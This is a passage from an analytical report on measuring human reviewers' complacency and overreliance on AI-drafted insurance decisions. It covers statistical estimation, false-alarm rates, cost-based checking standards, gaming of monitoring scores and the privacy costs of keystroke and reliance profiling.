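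Merritt and colleagues note that some researchers infer complacency only when someone misses an error. Others compare how often a person monitors the automation with an optimal rate. An eye tracker measures only how often the person looks, so these researchers still need a separate standard for how much checking is enough.

### Matching the criterion to the estimate

The insurer should choose a criterion according to what it wants the log to estimate.

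| What the log is meant to estimate | Suitable criterion | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in a reviewer's trust | Repeated ratings from the same reviewer | People round their answers or tire of giving them |
| The AI's influence on decisions | Switching after the reviewer has recorded a first answer | Answering first may change how people treat advice |
| Overreliance on wrong drafts | Decisions on drafts with known errors | Reviewers see few such drafts |
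| Attention | Eye tracking, with questions about what the reviewer saw | The equipment is intrusive, and looking isn't the same as understanding |
| Complacency | Observed checking compared with a standard of adequate checking | Someone has to set the standard for each kind of claim |

Asking people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice can change how much they rely on it. In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants who answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting wrong advice as those who saw the advice from the start. The researchers had expected answering first to make people less likely to accept wrong advice, as some earlier studies suggested. If the insurer tests reviewers by asking for a first answer, the results may overstate how much the reviewers normally rely on the AI.

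Stated trust is a sensible criterion for the insurer to use in deciding when to offer help. In another of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, participants saw reasons why the AI might be wrong whenever they had rated their trust above 8. Their acceptance of wrong advice in those decisions fell by 10% to 23%, and their final decisions became more accurate. An estimator could trigger the same warnings without asking for ratings.

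But even a perfect estimate of trust wouldn't show that the warnings were necessary. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the person.

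## Differences between people and the data an individual estimate needs

A model can predict how a group of reviewers will behave and still be wrong about every person in it. Suppose half of the insurer's reviewers accept 10% of wrong drafts and the other half accept 70%. A model of the average reviewer would predict 40%, which would give almost exactly the right monthly total of accepted wrong drafts for the department. But the prediction would be 30 percentage points too high for half the reviewers and 30 too low for the rest.

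Real groups may be similarly split. In the pilot studies for *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), many people said they had either ignored the AI's advice or relied on it heavily.

### How much people differ

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separated differences in deference from differences in judgment. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 1,338 people answered questions with an AI's advice. Everyone given the same task answered the same questions, and the researchers knew which of the AI's answers were wrong. In their model, better judgment helps a person on every question, while deference helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong:

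log odds of a correct answer, AI right = ease of question + judgment + deference

log odds of a correct answer, AI wrong = ease of question + judgment − deference

When people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, the standard deviation between people was 0.74 for judgment and 0.67 for deference. If the average person accepted half of the AI's wrong answers, someone with equal judgment who was one standard deviation more deferential would accept 66%, and someone one standard deviation less deferential would accept 34%. Deference varied less on book reviews (0.45) and slightly more on logic questions (0.73).

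Professionals also differ in how much AI assistance helps them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), 140 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without AI. Across all conditions, the AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale and increased another's by 1.3. The radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

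Some of that range was luck, because most of the radiologists read only 30 cases with the AI and 30 without it. After the researchers adjusted for this, the half who benefited more gained an average of 0.47 points and the other half lost 0.36. These figures measure the AI's effect on accuracy. They don't show who relied on it too much, because a radiologist can do badly by following wrong advice or by ignoring good advice.

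### Traits that predict little

The insurer can't rely on a CV or a personality test to show who is likely to become complacent. Yu and colleagues tried to predict the AI's effect on radiologists from their years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. The radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points, and those predicted to benefit less gained 0.09, so the model didn't identify who would benefit more. Accuracy without AI didn't reliably predict the effect either.

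Results on the effect of age are mixed. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), people were 0.36 percentage points less likely to rely on the AI's advice for each additional year of age, or about 11 points less likely at 60 than at 30. Gender made no detectable difference. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found no effect of age among adults, although only one of its studies included people aged 65 or over.

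A person's confidence in a particular answer may matter more than traits such as age. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, each one-point drop in confidence on a 100-point scale made people 0.49 percentage points more likely to change their decision. A 20-point drop would therefore have about the same effect as being 27 years younger. Most people's confidence can easily change that much from one file to the next.

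Need for cognition, the enjoyment of mental effort, plausibly predicts checking. In their later experiment with probe questions, Swaroop and colleagues found that people labelled overreliers scored lower on it and on openness. The paper reports correlations of −0.41 and −0.47, but these don't fit its p-values. With 147 people, those p-values correspond to correlations of about −0.17 and −0.19, which would account for only 3% or 4% of the variation. After the task, overreliers also reported less effort and less pressure. These reports are closer to complacency than any personality trait is, but an employer couldn't have had them in advance.

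Studies that test many traits will find some links by chance. In *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*, Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang (2024) measured 28 traits in 52 students. The students kept a moving circle on target while an imperfect alarm flagged threats in photographs. The researchers recorded five kinds of behaviour, such as accepting the alarm's silence without checking the photographs. About seven of the 140 possible correlations would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the researchers report four. One suggests that people who like taking risks were less likely to accept the alarm's silence without checking. The researchers call the study exploratory and advise caution.

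### Cognitive style or skill?

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) studied whether reflective people respond to AI differently from intuitive ones. Each of the 202 participants judged whether 30 patients had diabetes, and 149 participants had some form of help from an AI that was 87% accurate. Participants also answered three questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. The researchers classed those who got all three right as reflective, those who got none right as intuitive and the rest as moderately reflective.

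Li and colleagues first use data from unaided participants to model how people weigh information such as age and blood glucose. They then estimate how far the AI's advice shifts those weights for each person. When the advice appeared from the start, it seemed to influence reflective people more than others. The researchers suggest that reflective people may have noticed how accurate the AI was.

But reflective people may have been better at the task. When a person gave no first answer, the model estimates what they would have decided without the AI from how an average participant would decide, so it can wrongly count a skilled person's extra agreement with an accurate AI as the AI's influence. When people did answer first and the AI contradicted them, its influence did not differ significantly among the three groups.

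### Mixtures of decision types

Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and Match*, replace the average person with several types of decision-maker. Each type forms its own judgment, combines it with the AI's stated confidence, and compares the expected value, or utility, of accepting and rejecting the advice. The types differ in how they judge cases, how heavily they penalize a mistake and how sensitive they are to differences in utility:

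P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sensitivity × (utility of accepting − utility of rejecting)))

Lu and colleagues fitted the model to data from three earlier studies. For each task, they tried between two and six types and chose the number that best balanced fit against complexity.

| Task | Type | Penalty for a mistake | Sensitivity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | I | 0.81 | 2.41 | 26% |
| Diabetes | II | 0.92 | 4.72 | 74% |
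| Loan risk | I | 0.44 | 3.24 | 29% |
| Loan risk | II | 0.52 | 4.73 | 38% |
| Loan risk | III | 0.66 | 7.25 | 33% |
| Income | I | 0.61 | 1.83 | 13% |
| Income | II | 0.93 | 4.40 | 87% |

If accepting the AI's diabetes prediction were worse than rejecting it by 0.2 units of utility, people of type I would still accept it 38% of the time and people of type II 28%. People of type I are therefore more likely to accept advice that looks doubtful, but they are also more likely to reject advice that looks good.

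The mixture gave better probability estimates than six alternatives on all three tasks, but it was the most accurate at predicting whether people would accept or reject only on the diabetes task. It was also about as accurate as a model trained on unaided decisions at inferring what people would have decided alone. If that held for insurance claims, the insurer would need fewer unaided trials, though the inference depends on the mixture's assumptions about how people judge cases and combine their judgment with advice.

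The model gives each decision, rather than each person, its own mixture of types. It predicts the mixture for a new decision from similar cases, not from the same person's history. The 26% in the table is therefore the average weight of type I across decisions, not the share of participants who were type I. Lu and colleagues also tested the model on a random fifth of the decisions, so the same people could appear in both the training and test data. An insurer could use such a model to identify claims on which reviewers tend to accept doubtful advice, but not to sort its reviewers into types.

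### Whether reliance is a stable trait

A label is useful to an employer only if it still fits the person a month later. In their 2023 experiments, Swaroop and colleagues labelled each person as an overrelier or not in each half of a 20-minute session. The first label predicted the second, and the test statistics imply that about 70% of people kept the same label, when 50% would have done so by chance.

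The label was less stable when conditions changed. In one experiment, people worked four shifts, with a timer in every other shift. A person's label in the first shift predicted their label for the other three only when the first shift had a timer. Without one, only about 54% seem to have kept their label. This comparison included only 41 people, but it suggests that a log from a quiet week may be a poor guide to how someone works in a busy one.

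Some people's labels may have changed even though their behaviour didn't. At the speed they worked, they saw only about four to six imperfect recommendations in each half, so one or two lucky guesses could change someone's label.

*Tailored to you* (2026) found that, over repeated sessions with language models, people differed far more in how much advice they took (a variance of 1.29) than in how that amount changed per session (0.01). Someone whose trend was one standard deviation from the average would need roughly 11 sessions to move as far from their starting point as people typically differed from one another. This is some evidence of a lasting tendency to take advice. But a person can take a steady amount of advice while becoming less careful about which advice they take, and the study's model of overreliance had no term for change between sessions.

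It is less clear whether people rely on different AI systems in a consistent way. In Riedl and Weidmann's main dataset, each of the 667 people worked with only one of two language models. The three tasks in *Mix and Match* came from separate studies, so their different mixtures of types don't show whether a person's type changes between tasks. Swaroop and colleagues expect overreliance to depend on the task, the form of the advice and even the day, and recommend estimating it again for each new task. For the insurer, this would mean collecting new data whenever it changed the AI or moved a reviewer to another type of claim.

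### How many errors it takes

Collecting those data is slow when the AI is accurate. If it errs in 2% of drafts, a reviewer must handle about 1,500 drafts to encounter 30 natural errors. At 100 drafts a day, that takes three working weeks, and someone still has to find out which drafts were wrong.

Thirty errors also give only a rough estimate. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is:

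margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of wrong drafts the reviewer accepted and n is the number of wrong drafts. If the reviewer accepted 15 of the 30, the margin is about 18 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 68%.

| Wrong drafts seen | Drafts reviewed if 2% are wrong | Margin around an observed 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 31 points |
| 30 | 1,500 | 18 points |
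| 100 | 5,000 | 10 points |
| 384 | 19,200 | 5 points |

Comparing two reviewers takes even more data. If each has seen 30 errors, the margin for the difference between them is about 25 points, so rates of 40% and 60% are not reliably different. Separate estimates for broken windows and disputed injuries would divide the same errors into smaller groups. And if the AI improves until only 0.2% of drafts are wrong, collecting 30 errors will take 15,000 drafts.

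An average over three weeks can also hide the change the manager is looking for. Participants in the 1993 monitoring experiment fell behind after about 20 minutes under automation. A reviewer who is attentive every morning and careless every afternoon might accept 50% of wrong drafts overall. Thirty errors would barely be enough to reveal the difference between mornings and afternoons.

A model can predict a person's decisions well without learning much about how they respond to the AI's mistakes. Li, Lu and Yin fitted their model using 15 decisions per person, and it correctly predicted 80% of the remaining decisions when advice appeared from the start. But with an AI that is 87% accurate, only about two of 15 decisions involve wrong advice, so most of what the model learned about each person's response to advice came from cases in which the advice was right.

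### Borrowing information from other people

Partial pooling makes better use of a few errors by combining a person's record with what the analyst knows about the group. Suppose the insurer's past tests suggest that its reviewers accept 20% of wrong drafts on average, with a spread that fits a Beta(2, 8) distribution. The analyst uses this as the prior, or starting estimate, for each reviewer. It counts as much as ten earlier errors, of which the reviewer accepted two:

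pooled estimate = (2 + wrong drafts accepted) ÷ (10 + wrong drafts seen)

A reviewer who has accepted three of four wrong drafts has a raw rate of 75%. The pooled estimate is 5 ÷ 14, or about 36%.

| Wrong drafts accepted | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 14% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 36% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 64% |
| 300 of 400 | 75% | 74% |

The lower figure is sensible because three acceptances out of four can easily be bad luck. Among 200 reviewers who each truly accept 20% of wrong drafts, about five would accept at least three of their first four. An employer that ranked reviewers by raw rates would put those five at the top of its list, even though they are no more complacent than the rest. With the prior, the reviewer in the example has only about a 13% chance of truly accepting more than half of wrong drafts. Pooling improves the estimate, but four wrong drafts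 still provide little information, and the 95% range runs from 14% to 61%.

Luck can also make an ineffective intervention seem to work. If the insurer retrains the reviewers who missed the most errors in March, they will probably do better in April even if the training is useless, because some were just unlucky in March. Yu and colleagues showed this with their radiologists. When they used the same cases to calculate accuracy without AI and the AI's effect, the least accurate radiologists seemed to gain the most. The pattern was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

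Pooling pulls estimates for unusual people towards the average. If a reviewer accepts 75% of wrong drafts, the pooled estimate after four wrong drafts will average only 36%. Under the Beta(2, 8) prior, fewer than one reviewer in 2,000 accepts more than 70% of wrong drafts, so it takes a lot of evidence to bring the estimate close to 75%. A very careless reviewer is therefore easy to miss, and an exceptionally careful one looks more ordinary than they are.

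The prior also has to come from comparable people. A prior based on experienced reviewers may be wrong for new ones, and one based on online volunteers may be wrong for both. The insurer could use a separate prior for each team, but two reviewers on different teams with identical records would then get different estimates because of their colleagues' behaviour. That may improve predictions on average, but it is hard to justify to the reviewer with the worse estimate.

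Riedl and Weidmann used partial pooling because most participants had answered only three questions alone. The typical uncertainty about one person's ability (0.91) was larger than the standard deviation between people (0.85). They could still estimate how much ability varied in the group, but they "make no claims about individual users". A manager with only three or four known errors per reviewer has the same reason to be cautious about judging individual reviewers.

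### When the same number means different things

More data won't help if a measure means different things for different people. Psychologists say a measure has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying level of what it measures get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to.

Dwell time is likely to fail this test. Suppose two reviewers each spend a minute on a 300-word draft. One reads 300 words a minute and finishes it. The other is working in a second language, reads 150 words a minute and gets halfway. A rule that flags anyone who takes less than 90 seconds would wrongly flag the first reviewer if they had checked the draft properly. If the second reviewer stayed for 90 seconds, the rule would clear them even though they had read only three quarters of the draft.

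Assistive technology can change what logged events mean. A blind reviewer who uses a screen reader may listen to a whole draft without scrolling or moving the mouse. Dictation software may insert a long passage all at once, which some logs could record as pasted text. Someone who finds typing painful may make only essential edits, so a low edit count wouldn't show that they read less carefully.

The closest evidence comes from Padmakumar and colleagues' study, in which one cluster of programmers understood their code well despite high offloading scores, while others with similar scores understood theirs poorly. The study didn't formally test invariance, and it didn't compare native speakers with second-language speakers or users of assistive technology with non-users.

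The insurer could test its own measures with seeded errors. If dwell time means the same thing for everyone, native and second-language readers who are equally skilled at the work and spend equally long on similar drafts should catch about the same share of errors. But if only four reviewers work in a second language and each has seen 30 errors, the margin of error around an observed catch rate of 50% for that group is at least 9 points, so the insurer could miss a substantial difference.

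Comparing each reviewer with their own past avoids some of these problems. If a fast reader usually takes 40 seconds, the software treats that as normal and looks for a drop to 15 seconds. But this method detects only change, so it misses a reviewer who has never read the drafts.

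## False alarms: when accepting without checking is justified

A reviewer whose reading time drops is checking less than before but may still be checking enough, because the AI may have improved or the reviewer may have been checking more than necessary. Calling a reviewer complacent when they check enough is a false alarm, so the insurer has to decide how much checking is enough before it can count false alarms.

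### The objection of Moray and Inagaki

Moray and Inagaki wrote in 2000 that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" (quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). They thought the fault might instead lie in the design of the system. An operator with several instruments can't watch them all at once, so even one who follows the best possible schedule for checking them can miss a failure. To prove complacency, an accuser therefore has to show that the operator looked less often than the best schedule required, not just that they missed a failure.

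*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) explains that early researchers borrowed a schedule for checking from signal processing. Someone following a fluctuating gauge has to sample it more than twice per cycle of its fastest fluctuation. This standard leaves out the effort of looking and the harm a missed change would do, and it doesn't apply to an insurance draft, which doesn't fluctuate.

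In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey accept that complacency means monitoring below some standard or optimal level. They add that the shortfall should have a visible effect, usually a missed failure or a very late response. They attribute the shortfall to how people divide their attention, because complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. This explanation makes the label less of an accusation, but it doesn't specify how much monitoring is enough. Manzey's verification sampling partly supplies that standard by listing the checks that each diagnosis requires.

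The variable-reliability group in the 1993 monitoring experiment serves as a comparison, since it watched the automation more closely without doing measurably worse on its other tasks. But Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated an optimal monitoring schedule for a similar flight simulation and compared it with earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently but became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have moved them away from the optimum, so they may have been learning how often to look.

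### When a check is worth its cost

For the insurer, a simple rule can provide the missing standard. A reviewer should check a draft when:

p × d × L > c

Checking a draft is worthwhile when pdL > c, where p is the probability that the draft is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, and c is the cost of the check. If a check costs £5 of the reviewer's time and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs £500, checking is worthwhile when the AI errs in more than 1.25% of drafts.

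| | AI errs in 1% of drafts | AI errs in 3% of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of one check | £4 | £12 |
| Cost of one check | £5 | £5 |
| Expected total for 100 unchecked drafts | £500 | £1,500 |
| Expected total for 100 checked drafts | £600 | £800 |

If a reviewer approves 100 drafts unread, the log shows 100 quick approvals in both cases, even though the reviewer is right to do so only in the first.

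Checks can also be longer or shorter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who searches a draft for an error and is less and less likely to find one the longer they have already looked. The best time to spend is:

best checking time = κ × ln(error rate ÷ break-even error rate)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, repairing the error takes ten, and an uncaught error leads to 600 minutes of lost time later. The break-even error rate is then about 0.85%. Below that rate, any checking takes more time than it saves.

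| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Wrong drafts caught | Drafts with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, a reviewer who follows this model cuts their checking time by about two thirds and starts missing 42% of wrong drafts instead of 8%. The shorter dwell times and the additional missed seeded errors would both look like growing complacency, although the reviewer has checked the right amount throughout. A catch rate therefore also has to be judged against a standard that depends on the AI's error rate.

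The exact figures depend on how quickly people find errors, and Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers. Those reviewers checked more when told that errors were more common, but they checked either nearly everything or nearly nothing instead of adjusting gradually.

### What the reviewer knows and stands to lose

The rule also requires the reviewer to know the AI's error rate. In Lijo's example, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%. Someone who stops checking after 50 good drafts may be right, but those drafts are also compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

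The estimate can also go out of date. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated users learn how good an AI is only when they verify its answers. A reviewer who has stopped checking would similarly be slow to notice if an update raised the error rate from 1% to 3%. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when the expected loss on that draft doesn't justify it.

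The reviewer and the insurer may also face different losses. Suppose an uncaught error costs the insurer £500 but earns the reviewer only a reprimand, which they would pay £100 to avoid. If a check costs each of them £5, the insurer wants checks when the error rate is above 1.25%, but the reviewer has a reason to check only when it is above 6.25%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that workers with no bias can check less than their institution would like for this reason. In its model, a tiny difference in skill at checking can also switch a worker from verifying the AI's output to accepting it unchecked, so a sudden drop in checking isn't necessarily a lapse of attention.

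This reviewer is still checking too little by the insurer's standard at an error rate of 3%, but telling them to concentrate is unlikely to help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies in which people engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. *Misconceptions of human factors concepts* (2019) criticizes posters that urge staff to "overcome complacency", because they treat a problem of task design as one of motivation. A standard also has to be achievable. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) concludes from decades of research that vigilance declines quickly and that motivation often fails to prevent this.

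### When the average misleads

An average error rate can hide a group of drafts that need checking. If the AI errs in ten of 1,000 drafts, the 1% average seems low enough to justify skipping every check. But if all ten errors are in the 100 drafts about disputed injuries, those drafts have a 10% error rate, and each check on them is worth £40.

Errors can also occur together because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the AI misreads a policy clause and gets all 100 of that day's drafts wrong. The average error rate is still 1%, but one check could expose a £50,000 problem. If each check has an independent 80% chance of revealing it, the first is worth £400, the second £80, the third £16 and the fourth £3.20. At £5 a check, the reviewer should check three drafts before approving any and, if those three are correct, can approve the other 97 unread. A detector based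 only on the share of drafts opened would flag this reviewer.

Past losses are a poor guide to future losses when catastrophic errors are rare. If one error in a thousand costs £1 million and the rest cost £500 each, the average loss per error is about £1,500, so checking pays even at an error rate of 1%. But at that rate, a reviewer who handles 100 drafts a day would meet a £1 million error only about once in four years, and until then the average recorded loss would be £500.

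Aerossurance recounts a 2015 near miss in which track workers in Doncaster walked back along a line while trains were running. They had done so earlier without incident and assumed it would be safe again, but one safe walk is almost no evidence about a small chance of death.

A high standard of checking is easy to defend when a check is quick and the possible loss is enormous. The JOLT Digest, from the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned. Glancing at those instruments takes a second or two, so it is worth doing even if a failure is very unlikely.

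### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

A person can lose by following an AI too often, or by following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate the two by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the facts of the case, the person's own answer and the AI's, and makes the best possible use of them. The ideal decision-maker's score is the benchmark. Guo and colleagues then calculate the best score that this decision-maker could get if forced to follow the AI as often as the person did:

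reliance loss = benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level

discrimination loss = best score at the person's reliance level − the person's score

They divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and a baseline. The baseline is either always following the AI or never following it, whichever performs better.

Suppose three reviewers each disagree with the AI on 60 claims for broken windows and 40 for disputed injuries, and each claim has two possible decisions. The AI is right about 54 of the window claims and 10 of the injury claims. The reviewers can tell the two types of claim apart, but nothing else in the files shows who is right. The best strategy is to follow the AI on every window claim and keep their own decision on every injury claim, which gives each reviewer 84 correct decisions, compared with 64 for always following the AI.

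| | Reviewer E | Reviewer F | Reviewer G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI on windows | 40 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Followed the AI on injuries | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Correct decisions expected | 58 | 74 | 64 |
| Best score at the same reliance level | 84 | 74 | 64 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Discrimination loss | 26 | 0 | 0 |

E follows the AI in 60% of disagreements, which is exactly the ideal rate, but performs worst. F follows it in 80% and performs best. An employer who looked only at switch rates would flag F as complacent and not E. Even the ideal decision-maker accepts six wrong answers about windows, because nothing in those files reveals the mistake.

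The AI is right in 64 of the 100 disagreements, so G, who follows it every time, gets 64 decisions right. A reviewer who followed it in 64 disagreements chosen at random would get only about 54 right. That reviewer would be acting on a widely accepted view, described by Mikhaylova and colleagues, that people should follow an AI about as often as it is right.

G's score shows a limit of the framework. Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, even if they read none of the files, because they never choose between cases. The benchmark also ignores the cost of checking. If it cost £5 per file to tell windows from injuries, checking all 100 files would cost £500 and correct 20 of G's decisions, or £25 per correction. That is worthwhile if a wrong decision costs £500, but not if it costs £20.

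Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better than they were that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Accepting every answer unread would have been close to the best strategy, and participants did worse than if they had done so.

In another study, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it more than the ideal rate, but lost little by doing so. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the main analysis treated almost every case as unique, which gave the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight. An analysis that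 grouped similar cases supported the same conclusions.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The framework requires this first answer, so an insurer could use it in a test but not on its ordinary logs.

### Most flags can be wrong

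Suppose the insurer has settled on a standard and built a detector of complacency. The detector flags 80% of complacent reviewers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 85% of the others (its specificity). If 10% of 1,000 reviewers are complacent:

| | Complacent | Checking adequately | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

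Only 80 of the 215 flagged reviewers, or about 37%, are complacent. The detector is right about most people in each group, but there are nine times as many careful reviewers as complacent ones, so false flags outnumber correct ones. If only 2% of reviewers were complacent, about 10% of flags would be correct. A manager who ignored how rare complacency is would be committing base-rate neglect, which Mikhaylova and colleagues think may also explain overreliance on AI.

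Repeating the test may not help much, because the two tests are unlikely to make independent mistakes. A naturally fast reader will read fast in both weeks. If the mistakes were independent, about 76% of the reviewers flagged twice would be complacent.

Most detectors produce a score, and the employer chooses the threshold for a flag. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The best choice depends on what each mistake costs:

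flag when P(complacent) > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

Suppose missing a complacent reviewer costs the insurer £200. If a flag only triggers a reminder that wastes £10 of a careful reviewer's time, the insurer should flag anyone with more than about a 5% chance of being complacent. If a flag triggers a formal warning, and a wrongful warning costs £500, the insurer should flag only reviewers with more than about a 71% chance.

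| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are correct | Total cost with reminders | Total cost with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 60% | 21% | £4,600 | £181,000 |
| Middle | 80% | 85% | 37% | £5,350 | £71,500 |
| High | 50% | 97% | 65% | £10,270 | £23,500 |
| Flag nobody | 0% | 100% | No flags | £20,000 | £20,000 |

The low threshold is best for reminders, although four in five of its flags are wrong. For warnings, the insurer would do better to flag nobody than to use any of these thresholds.

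DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki (2020), writing about inattentive drivers of self-driving cars, observe that most researchers treat false alarms and missed cases as equally bad. The trust estimators' F1 scores were similarly limited because they didn't reflect the consequences of either mistake. DiMatteo and colleagues argue that many false alarms are tolerable if alerts still work when they are frequent. Reminders may not meet that condition, since doctors override about half of medication alerts, often appropriately.

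### The Autopilot Risk Score

In *AI Autopilot Risk*, Bhatnagar (2026) proposes a detector of this kind. The proposal appeared on Technical Disclosure Commons, a website where inventors publish technical ideas. The detector would continuously combine four kinds of signal into an Autopilot Risk Score and intervene to restore the user's attention when the score was high. Bhatnagar suggests using it with workplace AI assistants and in security monitoring and financial review.

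| Signal | Who it could wrongly flag |
|---|---|
| Response latency (time taken to respond) | An expert who recognizes a routine case, or someone who studied the file before the draft appeared |
| Acceptance patterns | Someone with easy cases or an AI that has improved |
| Dwell time | A fast reader, or someone who checks documents in another program |
| Session-level engagement | Someone who reads without clicking much, or uses a screen reader |

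Combining the four signals may not prevent false alarms, because all four can be misleading for the same reason. When the AI is accurate and a run of claims is easy, a careful reviewer would respond faster, accept more, spend less time on each draft and click less. Lijo's model predicts some of this change in a reviewer who checks exactly the right amount.

None of the signals measures how often the AI errs or how much harm an error would do, so the score doesn't measure risk as the checking rule defines it. A reviewer who skims £50 claims could get the same score as one who skims £50,000 claims.

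The abstract reports no validation against seeded errors or any other criterion, and no sensitivity or specificity. The signals are plausible, but readers can't estimate from the abstract how many flags would be correct. Bhatnagar proposes interventions that cause little disruption, so an employer could tolerate many false alarms when using them. Using the same score in a performance review would require much better evidence.

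### How people can game a score

Reviewers who know that the insurer scores them on rejections or reading time can improve both without checking anything, by leaving drafts open unread or rejecting a few at random. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 5% of them at random will, out of every 1,000 drafts, catch about one of the 20 wrong ones and delay about 49 good ones.

A rejection target can force careful reviewers to make mistakes. If the insurer expects them to reject 5% of drafts and only 2% are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error must also reject three good drafts in every hundred to meet the target.

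Gaming also makes the detector less accurate. If half of the 80 complacent reviewers it would have flagged learn to avoid detection, and the careful ones don't change their behavior, only 40 of the remaining 175 flags are correct, or about 23%. The careful reviewers it wrongly flags may then start padding their reading times too, which takes up the insurer's working time without improving any decision.

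It is harder to fake a score that combines the share of seeded errors a reviewer catches with the share of correct drafts they accept. Rejecting drafts at random raises the first share but lowers the second, and leaving a draft open changes neither.

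## The privacy costs of continuous reliance profiling

To score every reviewer on seeded errors every month, the insurer has to keep a reliance profile, a stored and regularly updated estimate of how an identified person relies on AI. Many employers already collect broadly similar data. *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. Even an accurate profile reduces the reviewer's privacy, because it contains much more than the manager needs to know about checking.

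### What a profile reveals

Most measurements in a reliance profile also reveal things about the reviewer other than reliance. A reviewer's unaided accuracy shows how competent they are at the job, and their switching probability shows how readily they give up their own view when software contradicts them. Dwell times show how fast they work and, over a whole day, when they slow down or tire. A reviewer who uses a screen reader produces an unusual pattern of scrolling and clicking, so the log may expose a disability they never mentioned.

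Typing reveals more than clicks do, because people differ in how long they hold each key and how long they pause before the next. *TypeNet* (Acien et al., 2021) trained a neural network to recognise people by this rhythm. Given five earlier samples of about 50 keystrokes from each person, the network had an equal error rate of 2.2% on physical keyboards, meaning it wrongly rejected 2.2% of genuine matches and accepted 2.2% of false ones. At that rate, comparing an unnamed sample with samples from 1,000 employees would produce about 22 false matches, but in a team of 50 it would produce about one. Removing the names from a team's keystroke log therefore does little to make it anonymous if the employer has other samples of the same people's typing. The offloading study recorded every keystroke, so its recordings would carry this risk.

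Typing may also expose moods and illnesses. *Identifying Emotional States Using Keystroke Dynamics* (Epp, Lippold and Mandryk, 2011) compared people's typing with their own reports of how they felt. Its models distinguished states such as hesitance, nervousness and tiredness with 77% to 88% accuracy, but the study was small, so accuracy for a new person could be much lower. *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (Giancardo and colleagues, 2016) used only how long keys stayed down to distinguish 42 people in the early stages of the disease from 43 people without it. Its measure scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals* (White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz, 2018) used mouse movements, among other signals, to identify people whose searches suggested a diagnosis.

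These results don't mean that an employer could diagnose its staff. A test with a score of 0.81 might catch about three quarters of cases and wrongly flag about a quarter of everyone else. If 20 of 10,000 employees had early Parkinson's disease, such a test would flag 15 of them and about 2,500 others, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. The employer could still act on a wrong guess, for instance by passing someone over for promotion, and the employee might never find out why.

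### How monitoring affects stress and performance

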